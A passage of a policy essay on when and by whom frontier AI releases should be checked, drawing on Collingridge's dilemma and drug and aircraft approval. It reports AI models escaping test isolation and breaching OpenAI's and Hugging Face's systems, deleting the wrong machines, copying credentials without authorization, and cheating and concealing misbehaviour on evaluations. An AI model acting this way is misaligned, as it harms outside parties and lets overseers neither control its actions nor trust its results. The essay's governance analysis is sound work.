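# Taking AI from research to public release: the stages, and who should have a say at each

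## The stages from laboratory to mass use, and the kinds of say

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A single model can write, program, answer medical questions and operate other software on its own. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model usually passes through six stages: training, internal use by the developer's staff, testing by outsiders, limited release to selected users, general release, and the period after release. At each stage, someone decides whether the work continues.

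A model can cause harm well before its general release to the public. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a guide to company practice, warned that a high-risk system may do damage before release if it leaks, someone steals it, or it misbehaves while the company's own staff are using it.

### One model through six stages

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, is a convenient example of the path from laboratory to mass use because the developer, an outside tester and the press all documented its progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides this path into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Six stages are more useful for deciding who should have a say, because different people handle the model at each.

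During training, the model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the company's computers adjust repeatedly. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI trained it on public internet material, data from third parties, and text from users and paid trainers. The company then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and the training process rewards the successful ones. At this stage, only research staff and the company's automated systems have access to the model, which often exists in several versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which the company uses for some of its risk tests.

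Another danger here, besides theft, is that the model acts on the outside world during a test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company ran models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the tests. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

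Internal use begins when the developer's staff start to work with the model, mostly on programming and research, which gives it access to real machines and data. In one case from OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol, an employee authorized the model to delete three remote virtual machines. The model could not find them under the names given and ran its destructive cleanup on three others without asking, which may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, the model copied stored login credentials from one machine to another without the user's authorization to keep a job running. OpenAI found that actions this severe were more common than with the previous model, GPT-5.5, though still rare.

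Companies have started to treat the move to internal use as a separate decision. In February 2026 Anthropic delayed widespread staff use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review of its behavior, which it had not done for any earlier model. Internal use also produces evidence that tests do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that failed during limited staff use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the failures.

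In outside testing, a few people who do not work for the developer examine the model. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an online interface, without holding the weights. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the model's raw written reasoning. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. It got about 11 hours when it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, but it considered neither figure robust.

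Because so few people have access at this stage, false reassurance is a greater worry than direct harm. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its text. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

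The stages overlap in practice. Limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol began on June 26, 2026, the date of METR's report, and OpenAI kept outside experts working on the safeguards during it. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government. At this stage, real customers can misuse the model or find that its safeguards obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI also complained that such an arrangement keeps the best tools from people outside the group who defend computer systems. Some models don't go beyond limited release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

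General release followed on July 9, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). From then on, anyone who signed up could use the model, including people with time and reason to look for ways around its safeguards. Wider use also means that even rare faults occur many times. Before the release, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a billion replies would include about 86,000 violations.

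A model keeps changing after release, and so do the attacks on it. OpenAI committed to running automated attacks against GPT-5.6 continuously and to fixing the weaknesses that users report. In August it launched updated versions, which it tested again, this time with evaluations specific to users under 18. The company can also withdraw a model it hosts. OpenAI's release notes (2026) gave one month's notice that the company would remove an older model, GPT-5.4, from its programming tool Codex on August 31 for users who sign in through ChatGPT.

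### Products with one purpose, and models with open weights

A driverless car or a program that reads X-rays does one job and takes a different path to release. The developer can state in advance where the product will work and what counts as failure, so a regulator can ask for a specific measure, such as missed tumors per thousand scans. Internal use hardly matters, because the company has little use for such a product in its own work. The developer instead has to prove the product in supervised trials, where a car drives on public roads with a person ready to take the wheel, and a diagnostic tool runs alongside doctors who still make the decision. Sometimes these trials take place in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator supervises the testing of a new product for a limited time. General release then typically covers a stated use or area, and the company may need a further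 decision to add another disease or city.

A general-purpose model has no such boundary. Its release makes thousands of uses possible at once, most of which nobody has tested individually. OpenAI has acknowledged that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone download the model and run it on their own machines. It cannot recall those copies, even if it later publishes a better version. Most of the protections around GPT-5.6 Sol depend on OpenAI running the model itself: the classifiers that check answers as the model generates them, the review of suspicious accounts, and the option of withdrawal. Published weights keep only the model's trained refusals, which a skilled user can remove with further training. General release is therefore the last decision anyone can enforce for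 an open-weight model, so evidence that could be gathered after release for a hosted model has to be gathered before release. The same reasoning applies to theft, which in effect releases the weights to whoever holds the stolen copy.

### Companies, regulators and the public

Companies hold most of the information and make most of the decisions. They know what went into training, see internal incidents and choose what outside testers may examine. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* keeps decisions about safeguards within the company and its board. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

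Regulators have the legal power to demand documents, fine a company or forbid a sale, if a legislature has granted it. They usually lack information, and often lack the staff to interpret it. Governments can also ask companies to do things that no specific law requires.

The public bears much of the risk. It includes users, who choose to use the product, and non-users who are affected without choosing it, such as the owner of a hacked server, a patient whose hospital has bought a tool, or a pedestrian in front of a driverless car. It also includes the elected bodies that act for both. These groups can want different things. A paying user may resent a safeguard that protects non-users, and a process that consults only customers will tend to overlook them. Outside testers such as METR fall under none of these headings. They supply evidence, and have as much influence as the companies or the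 law allow.

### Five kinds of say

"Involving the public" or "working with regulators" can mean almost anything, so it helps to distinguish five rising degrees of influence.

- Being informed means learning what someone else has decided, and preferably why. Anyone who reads the GPT-5.6 system card has this much.
- Being consulted means giving a view before the decision, which the decision-maker remains free to ignore. OpenAI sought feedback from its preview partners on safeguards that got in the way of normal work.
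- Setting conditions means determining how the work may proceed. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that the Trump administration wanted GPT-5.6 to go out in steps, with approval of access customer by customer.
- Approving means that the work waits for a yes. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the public rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol after the administration had approved it.
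- Being able to halt means stopping work at any moment, even work that has already had its approval. OpenAI used this power over itself in August 2026: it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A government can influence a release in practice without having formal power over it. Reporters wrote of approval and permission for GPT-5.6, while OpenAI wrote of a request. Both descriptions have some basis. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* explains that the executive order of June 2026 asks companies to submit their strongest models for government review voluntarily. A company that will need the same government's goodwill for its next model has good reason to treat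 the request as an order, but it has no legal duty to do so, and another company might refuse. The general public had a smaller part in the launch. OpenAI described discussions only with the government and with partners.

### Checkpoints, safety cases and legal regimes

A checkpoint is a point where work may not continue until a named party decides that it meets a stated condition. Many company safety policies contain something like this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt deployment, and even development, if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards against them are ready. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a risk area until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk, and at the higher "Critical" level it requires such safeguards during development too. Whoever interprets "sufficiently" controls the checkpoint.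 A company can also stop when no checkpoint requires it to. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, though it states that its safety policy did not oblige it to. A company can reverse a voluntary decision like this without breaking any rule.

The evidence at a checkpoint may be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* borrows the idea from other safety-critical industries and calls it an aspiration, which the company does not yet expect to meet with the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. A safety case adds to test scores a written explanation of why they support the conclusion. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why this is needed. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehavior, since this suggested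 that the company would catch worse. METR added that it might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehavior, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A low count of incidents could therefore mean either that a model behaves better or that it hides misbehavior better, and readers need the argument to judge which conclusion is justified.

The law can give the release decision to a regulator or leave it to the company. Under an approval regime, a company may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has agreed, as with new medicines. Under a disclosure regime, the company decides on release but must publish its safety rules and report incidents, as California's law on frontier models requires. A disclosure regime gives the public and the regulator the lowest kind of say before release, and otherwise relies on embarrassment, lawsuits and penalties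 to influence the company's conduct.

As of December 2026, companies still make most release decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems said (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's newest model and limits on its use by staff (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In both cases the company set the standard and judged whether its model met it. Governments intervene more often than they did a year earlier. The Trump administration reconsidered its hands-off approach as models grew stronger, and one result was the staggered release of GPT-5.6. Amodei has suggested a law that would let a federal center decide when a pause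 in training is warranted. Congress may be more receptive than before. CyberScoop describes a voter backlash against AI in the November midterm elections, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised in September that a Democratic majority would make AI regulation a top priority.

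## How to decide where a checkpoint belongs

A company or regulator that wants a checkpoint has to decide which of the six stages it belongs at. If the checkpoint comes too early, nobody can yet tell whether the model is dangerous. If it comes too late, the harm may already have happened, or too many people may depend on the product for anyone to withdraw it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

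### Collingridge's dilemma

People can prevent a technology's harm only if they know it is coming and can still change the technology. Collingridge argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. His example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded gasoline. Once those effects were plain, so much had been built around the car that changing it meant changing many other things too. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

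The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than count on better forecasting to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if mistakes come to light quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and take little time or money to fix. In practice this means keeping several technical options open, moving in small steps, and preferring projects with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost. He studied high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. All had long lead times, large units and high capital costs, which made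 mistakes expensive to correct.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that reversibility costs money and somebody has to decide how much to buy. For example, nobody in 1908 could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. Croy argued that if people knew nothing about the future, they would have no more reason to choose the reversible path than a random one, so Collingridge's advice depends on the kind of prediction that Collingridge ruled out. Croy would settle for a weaker rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

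I think this objection succeeds against the pure version of the theory, but it is weaker in practice because people can usually predict something.

 

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm by a familiar mechanism. A new factory's pollutants, for example, still follow known chemistry. Aviation and nuclear power are harder to predict, but they run at a limited number of sites with several layers of safeguards, and major accidents have been rare. Parson lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hard cases, which fairly describes a general-purpose model. Some of a model's risks are still familiar, since a break-in to a hospital's computers does the same damage whether a person or a model found the way in.

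### Testing the advice on open weights

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the weights of WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft discovered its mistake quickly and with little effort but still could not correct it, so publishing weights fails Collingridge's test however good the monitoring afterwards. Hosting sites can take copies down, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find or keep a copy.

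Other parts of Collingridge's advice favor open weights. He wanted many small units and a variety of options, so that society would not depend on a few large suppliers. Published weights let hospitals run models on their own machines, researchers look for faults, and poorer countries adapt models they could not afford to train. For a model too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes separating advanced open-weight models from the rest and tying their openness to demonstrated safety. It also warns that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not proof of safety.

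A developer can release a model gradually by first hosting it, then giving auditors full access, and publishing the weights last. The tests must also cover what outsiders will be able to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tests of worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. OpenAI ran similar tests on its 2025 gpt-oss models and reported that the versions it had retrained for harm stayed below its high-capability thresholds.

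Some people would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This stops a regulator from blocking a model that gives attackers nothing new. But several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal, so whoever runs the checkpoint also needs a limit on the total risk.

### Four questions for each stage

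Reversibility is one of four things to establish about a stage before deciding whether it needs a checkpoint:

1. Can harm already happen here?
2. Can the step be undone?
3. Does the needed evidence exist yet?
4. Who has both the knowledge and the right to decide?

A checkpoint has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. For a frontier model, that can mean before any customer has access, because the model can do harm during internal tests, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

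Undoing a step involves more than switching off the model. A company can withdraw a hosted model within minutes, but that won't restore files the model deleted or take back a password it leaked to an attacker. Withdrawal also becomes harder as customers build their own products on the model, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described.

Evidence about different risks becomes available at different stages. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) recommends working out, for each risk, the stage at which there is enough information to judge it and which staff have the knowledge to do so. Some evidence does not exist until people use the model. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. If a decision needs evidence that only comes from use, the company should take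 a smaller step first, such as a trial with a few hundred users whose access it can cut off. Drug regulators likewise require small trials before large ones.

Knowledge and the right to decide usually belong to different people. The developer knows most, but it gains from release and has commercial reasons to withhold information. Parson argues that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and private, while the harms are delayed and fall on the public. Collingridge also distrusted experts who work for the organizations they advise. One of his examples was Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set the wrong threshold for safe exposure.

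People who may suffer the harm have a better claim to decide, in person or through a body that answers to them. Collingridge thought that learning from mistakes required different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. He never explained how to determine who counts as affected, as Genus and Stirling object. If hundreds of millions of people use a model, individual vetoes would block every release, so in practice the claim passes to elected governments and the regulators they appoint. The developer already has the evidence, but it is usually better to share that evidence with such a body than to let the developer decide.

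Whoever holds a checkpoint also needs the power to act. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on control over AI, lists what a well-founded challenge needs in order to change practice: a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical means to carry it out. An advisory panel fails this standard if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment.

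The table gives typical answers for a frontier model.

| Stage | Can harm happen? | Can the company undo the step? | What evidence exists? | Who knows most, and who bears the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, through theft or a test that reaches outside systems | It can stop a run but not recover stolen weights | Tests of early versions | The developer; owners of outside systems |
| Internal use | Yes, on real machines and data | It can cut access but may not recover lost data | Tests of the model, but little from daily work | The developer; its staff and outsiders |
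| Outside testing | Little, since few people have access | Yes | The testers are producing it | The developer and testers; the public that relies on them |
| Limited release | Yes, on a small scale | Mostly, by withdrawing access | Test results and early reports from users | The developer and its partners; people the partners serve |
| General release | Yes, on a large scale | With difficulty if hosted; not with open weights | Most of it, except on rare faults and mass use | The developer, testers and perhaps a regulator; everyone |
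| After release | Yes | Only for later versions and hosted copies | Incidents and patterns of use | The developer and large users; everyone |

A checkpoint is most justified just before a step that can cause serious harm and that nobody can undo. If the necessary evidence is missing, whoever controls the checkpoint can refuse the step or allow a smaller one that would provide that evidence.

### A worked example

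Every checkpoint costs something, so it helps to compare the cost with the harm it prevents. A checkpoint pays if

p·s·H > D + (1 − p)·f·B

On the left, p is the chance that the model has a dangerous flaw, s is the share of such flaws that the check catches, and H is the harm averted by catching one. On the right, D is the loss from delay, f is the share of sound models that the check blocks, and B is the loss from blocking one.

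As an example with invented figures, suppose p is 2%, s is 60%, H is $50 billion, D is $0.2 billion, f is 5% and B is $2 billion. The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.6 × $50 billion, or $0.60 billion. The expected cost is $0.2 billion for the delay plus 0.98 × 0.05 × $2 billion for wrong blocks, or about $0.30 billion. The checkpoint is worth having, and would be for any p above about 1% if the other figures stayed the same.

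A second check would have fewer flaws to find. Out of 100,000 such models, 2,000 would have a dangerous flaw, and the first check would catch 1,200 of them and pass 800. It would also pass 93,100 of the 98,000 sound models. So 800 of the 93,900 models that pass, or about 0.85%, would be dangerous. This is below break-even, so a second check with the same accuracy and cost is not worth adding, even if it is fully independent and catches 60% of the remaining flaws. Repeating the first test would do worse, since it would tend to miss the same flaws.

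The result changes with the assumptions, as the following cases show. All amounts are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 0.60 | 0.30 | Yes |
| First check, but quick withdrawal limits H to 10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | No |
| Second check, catching 60% of remaining flaws | 0.26 | 0.30 | No |
| Second check for different flaws, catching 90% of those remaining | 0.38 | 0.30 | Yes |
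| Second check catching 60%, with H at 100 | 0.51 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Single check at release, after 20 of the 50 in harm has already occurred | 0.36 | 0.30 | Barely |
| Single check before internal use, catching only 40% of flaws | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |

In this example, a second check is worth adding if it catches more than about 70% of what the first one missed. That is more likely if it tests something different, such as what the model does with access to real machines when the first check covered only its answers to dangerous questions. Greater harm lowers the threshold, so if H is above roughly $59 billion, even the second check that catches 60% is worth adding.

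The last two rows quantify Collingridge's dilemma. An earlier check can avert more harm, but it can catch a smaller share of flaws because less evidence exists. If $20 billion of the harm would come before release, a check before internal use is better than one at release as long as it costs the same and catches more than 36% of flaws.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula adds up dollars without considering who gains or loses them. Delay costs the developer and its customers, while much of the harm may fall on people who never used the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that lawsuits and lost business would make the developer pay a tenth of the $50 billion. The check would then cost the developer $0.30 billion and bring it an expected gain of only $0.06 billion, so it would rationally skip a check that benefits society. This is a strong reason not to leave the calculation to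 the developer alone.

The formula also leaves out consent. A patient may accept the risk of a drug in the hope of a cure, but the owner of a hacked server never agreed to the risk. Even a large expected gain does not entitle a company to impose risk on people who have not accepted it, and they may reasonably demand a say.

The most serious difficulty is deep uncertainty about p, where informed people cannot agree even roughly on the probability. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes an MIT-led survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. Those judgments concern AI as a whole, and nobody can convert them into a figure for one model. Collingridge rejected expected-gain calculations for new technologies altogether because of such uncertainty.

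The holder of a checkpoint can still use this calculation without knowing p, by asking whether p could plausibly exceed the break-even of 1%. The holder can also compare the two possible mistakes. If p is really 0.1%, the first check in the example wastes about $0.27 billion. If p is really 10%, skipping that check forgoes about $2.7 billion, ten times as much. A holder who cannot choose between these estimates has good reason to pay for the check, at least when the step is irreversible.

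### Where existing rules look for risk

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* found that governance documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring, rather than with the collection and processing of data. It used a language model to sort laws, standards and similar documents by the OECD's six stages, which run from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The paper calls the focus on late stages a "post-hoc framing" and recommends more attention to risk at the data stage. Risks specific to frontier AI tended to get little coverage or to appear at only a few stages.

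The analysis covers more than 1,000 documents, mostly from the United States, as they stood on March 23, 2026. The initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes the patterns as indicative until further validation. The language model also misapplied one category, "governance failure", so badly that the initiative disregards its apparent prominence. The underlying archive includes proposed as well as enacted laws, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). The results therefore measure what lawmakers and standard-setters write about, and are weak evidence of what companies must do.

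A late checkpoint is reasonable for harms that appear only when many people use a product, because there is no evidence of them earlier. It is too late for stolen weights, damage during internal use, or a dangerous model whose weights are already public. The OECD's stages have no separate category for use inside the company, so the analysis cannot show how many deployment rules apply before the first customer has access.

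## Approval in stages for drugs and aircraft, and a design for AI

Makers of new medicines and aircraft must pass a series of checkpoints that a regulator controls. In 2023 and 2024, several authors asked whether frontier AI developers should have to do the same. The most detailed proposal is Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which takes its steps mainly from aircraft certification and some of its principles from drug regulation.

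### How the United States came to approve drugs

In the summer of 1937, Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug used to treat throat infections. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and Massengill shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous ingredient of antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining 234 gallons.

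A 1938 law required companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. The FDA had no power to check whether the drug worked.

Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in other countries had prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women, and it caused deformities in about 20,000 children, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it in the United States. The new law required companies to prove in clinical trials that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it gave the FDA 180 days to decide. The drug had to stay off the market until the agency approved it, even if the 180 days had passed. This default matters for any checkpoint, because an overworked regulator will sometimes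 miss its deadline.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then asks the FDA for permission to test on people, which takes up to 30 days, and an ethics board reviews the research plan. The trials expose more people at each phase:

- In phase I, fewer than 100 people take the drug over several months, so that researchers can find a safe dose.
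- In phase II, up to several hundred patients with the disease take it for up to two years, to show whether it works and what side effects it has.
- In phase III, up to 3,000 volunteers take it for one to four years, which gives firmer evidence on both questions.
- Phase IV follows approval, when researchers and the agency look for harm in ordinary use.

The company and the FDA agree in advance on endpoints, the measured outcomes that will count as success. If the real outcome takes too long to appear, they may accept a substitute, such as tumor shrinkage instead of remission.

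After phase III the company submits its results, and FDA reviewers typically take 6 to 10 months to decide. They can inspect the company's records and sites. In difficult cases they consult an advisory committee, which may include patients and consumer groups. If the agency delegates the decision to the committee, only members with scientific qualifications may vote, so patients have an advisory role but no part in the approval itself.

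Once a drug is on sale, doctors, insurers and companies report harm, and the FDA searches health records for more cases. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) found that the agency is much weaker after approval than before it. Before approval, a company has a strong incentive to cooperate because it wants to sell the drug.

### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs through type certification. The manufacturer first discusses its design with the agency and applies. The two sides then agree on the certification basis, a list of requirements the aircraft must be shown to meet. Most of these come from very specific federal rules. For example, emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and it set 32 for the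 Airbus A380.

A certification plan sets out the tests that will show compliance. The manufacturer runs these on the ground and in the air, often for thousands of flight hours, and the FAA repeats a sample with its own pilots. If the design passes, the manufacturer may build and sell it, subject to instructions for keeping it airworthy. The agency can ground an aircraft later, as it did with the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024.

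This system depends on honest information from the manufacturer. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement, and during certification it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge.

### Salvador's design for a frontier model

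Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration that would certify any model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and no known model had reached it when Salvador wrote. Congress has not created such an agency, and review under the executive order of June 2026 is voluntary for companies.

| Step | What the company does | What the regulator does |
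|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reports how much computing power it will use | Decides whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | Describes the model, its data, expected abilities, safeguards and security | Verifies the claims and authorizes training |
| Training | Tests intermediate versions and plans its experiments | Inspects the work, can pause it, and leads on the certification basis |
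| Showing compliance | Runs the experiments and argues that they meet each requirement | Repeats a sample and issues a "model deployment card" |
| After release | Repeats tests, reports incidents and gives notice of changes | Inspects, and can fine the company or revoke the certificate |

Before training, the company must predict how well intermediate versions of the model will score on tests, within a stated margin. If a version's scores fall outside that margin, the company must revise its forecasts and perhaps strengthen its security. If a model unexpectedly matched the best existing systems only a third of the way through training, for example, the board in charge could stop the run. Companies have a reason to forecast accurately, because predicting too low risks a pause and predicting too high means paying for security they don't need.

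The certification basis would contain requirements that experiments can test, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test of bias. If the model turned out to be able to browse the web by itself, the regulator might add a special condition requiring it to obey websites' rules for automated visitors. The company would write a safety case for requirements too abstract for a single test. The regulator would have full access to the model and could keep secret which experiments it planned to repeat.

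The deployment card states where the company may use the model, and any other use is illegal, including use by the company's own staff. A model that fails a requirement for public release might still qualify for a narrower setting. But Salvador's design does not require a company to move from few users to many, as drug trials do. A regulator could add this step by issuing a narrow card first and a wider one later. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests something similar, with tests in real conditions before approval.

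The public has very little say in this process. Salvador recommends asking for public comment when the regulator draws up its requirements, but the board that decides consists of machine-learning experts, officials and any consultants they call in. The public has no part in authorizing training, even though training may put their computers at risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants affected people to contribute, possibly through panels or juries. Those panels should not consist only of customers because, as the AI Now Institute points out, organizations often buy AI systems to use on other people, such as job applicants who never learn that software ranked their applications.

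### Five difficulties and Salvador's replies

Salvador grades twelve difficulties and calls five of them deep, meaning that approval cannot succeed without substantial further work on them.

A company could secretly use an uncertified model, or show the regulator one model and deploy another. Volkswagen similarly fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. An employee disobeyed instructions and explained the devices to US regulators. Salvador would therefore protect and reward whistleblowers, and develop technical ways to verify that the tested model is the one the company trained. Salvador also argues that large training runs are hard to hide, but this does little to prevent staff from secretly copying a model whose training was authorized.

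Companies have one strong reason to follow the rules. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell observe in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so they need to stay on good terms with the agency that decides whether to approve the next one. Salvador expects the same of AI companies because their best models are soon overtaken.

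Writing a complete list of requirements is also hard. Aviation rules draw on decades of accidents and even cover cases where both pilots are incapacitated and a flight attendant has to get into the cockpit. Frontier AI has no such history. Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators may assume future harms will resemble past ones. Two safeguards that each work alone may also fail when combined. Salvador proposes starting to draft requirements early, commissioning studies of new risks, and relying on broad principles until experience supports detailed rules.

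Even a good list is of little use without reliable tests. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval suits fields with "large samples and well-defined risks", which AI does not offer. Salvador proposes more research on testing and a stock of tests that companies never see. Tests were still unreliable in 2026. If a rule had limited models to tasks of, say, 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed or failed depending on how METR counted its cheating. Before a drug trial, the company and the FDA would have agreed on how to count the results.

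The computing threshold becomes less useful every year. Salvador cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, while chip performance per dollar doubles about every 2 years. Over four years, the first trend cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 64 (2^6), and the second cuts the price of computing power by a factor of 4 (2^2). Together they cut the cost of the same performance by a factor of 256, so a model that cost $150 million in 2024 would cost about $0.6 million in 2028. Salvador quotes a forecast of $1 million.

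A fixed threshold would then miss some capable models, because developers could reach the abilities of a 10^26 model with about 1.6 × 10^24 operations and avoid certification. It would also require more companies to apply, because a run of 10^26 operations would cost a quarter as much. Salvador suggests several tiers of scrutiny and a regulator that can move the thresholds. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California's disclosure law still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

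Salvador worries that delays from the approval process could make the United States lose its lead over China. The proposal saves time by having the experiments planned during training, and Salvador expects the process to speed up with practice. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022.

This reply is out of date. Salvador assumed that a developer would release a new generation every one to two years, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, launched updated versions in August and was deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September. A regulator that spent several months reviewing each release separately could not keep up. It would have to approve a family of models together with limits on how far they may change, much as the FDA already does for some medical software.

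### Whether to approve models or their uses

A drug company seeks approval to treat a specific disease, and doctors and insurers can still decline to prescribe or pay for the drug. A frontier model has many uses and few such intermediaries. The AI Now Institute therefore concludes that FDA-style approval suits particular applications, such as a diagnostic program, better than the general-purpose models they are built on. For those models, it would require at least documentation of the model and its training data. It also suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

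The Ada Lovelace Institute would put the main checkpoint at the model itself, because a flaw there can spread to every product built on it. It would add another checkpoint for high-risk applications. Salvador also rejects regulating only applications. Thieves can steal a model, and a company can misuse it internally, before anyone builds an application on it. Regulators of applications would also lack the access they need to judge the model.

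Both sides are right about different risks. A regulator can examine a model's security and a short list of severe dangers, such as its ability to break into computer networks, without knowing all its uses. The medical regulator should judge whether the model reads X-rays well enough for a hospital.

The same division helps with proof of benefit, which Salvador's design leaves out. The FDA weighs safety against effectiveness and can accept serious side effects in a drug for a deadly disease. A regulator that considers only harm can't make that trade-off, and would hold a model that speeds up medical research to the same limit on harm as one that mostly writes advertisements. The AI Now Institute argues that regulators need evidence of specific benefits, and that profit or growth should not be the main measure. It also notes that makers of general-purpose systems rarely make claims precise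 enough to test. Most evidence of benefit will therefore have to come from applications.

### Harm before sale, and copies after it

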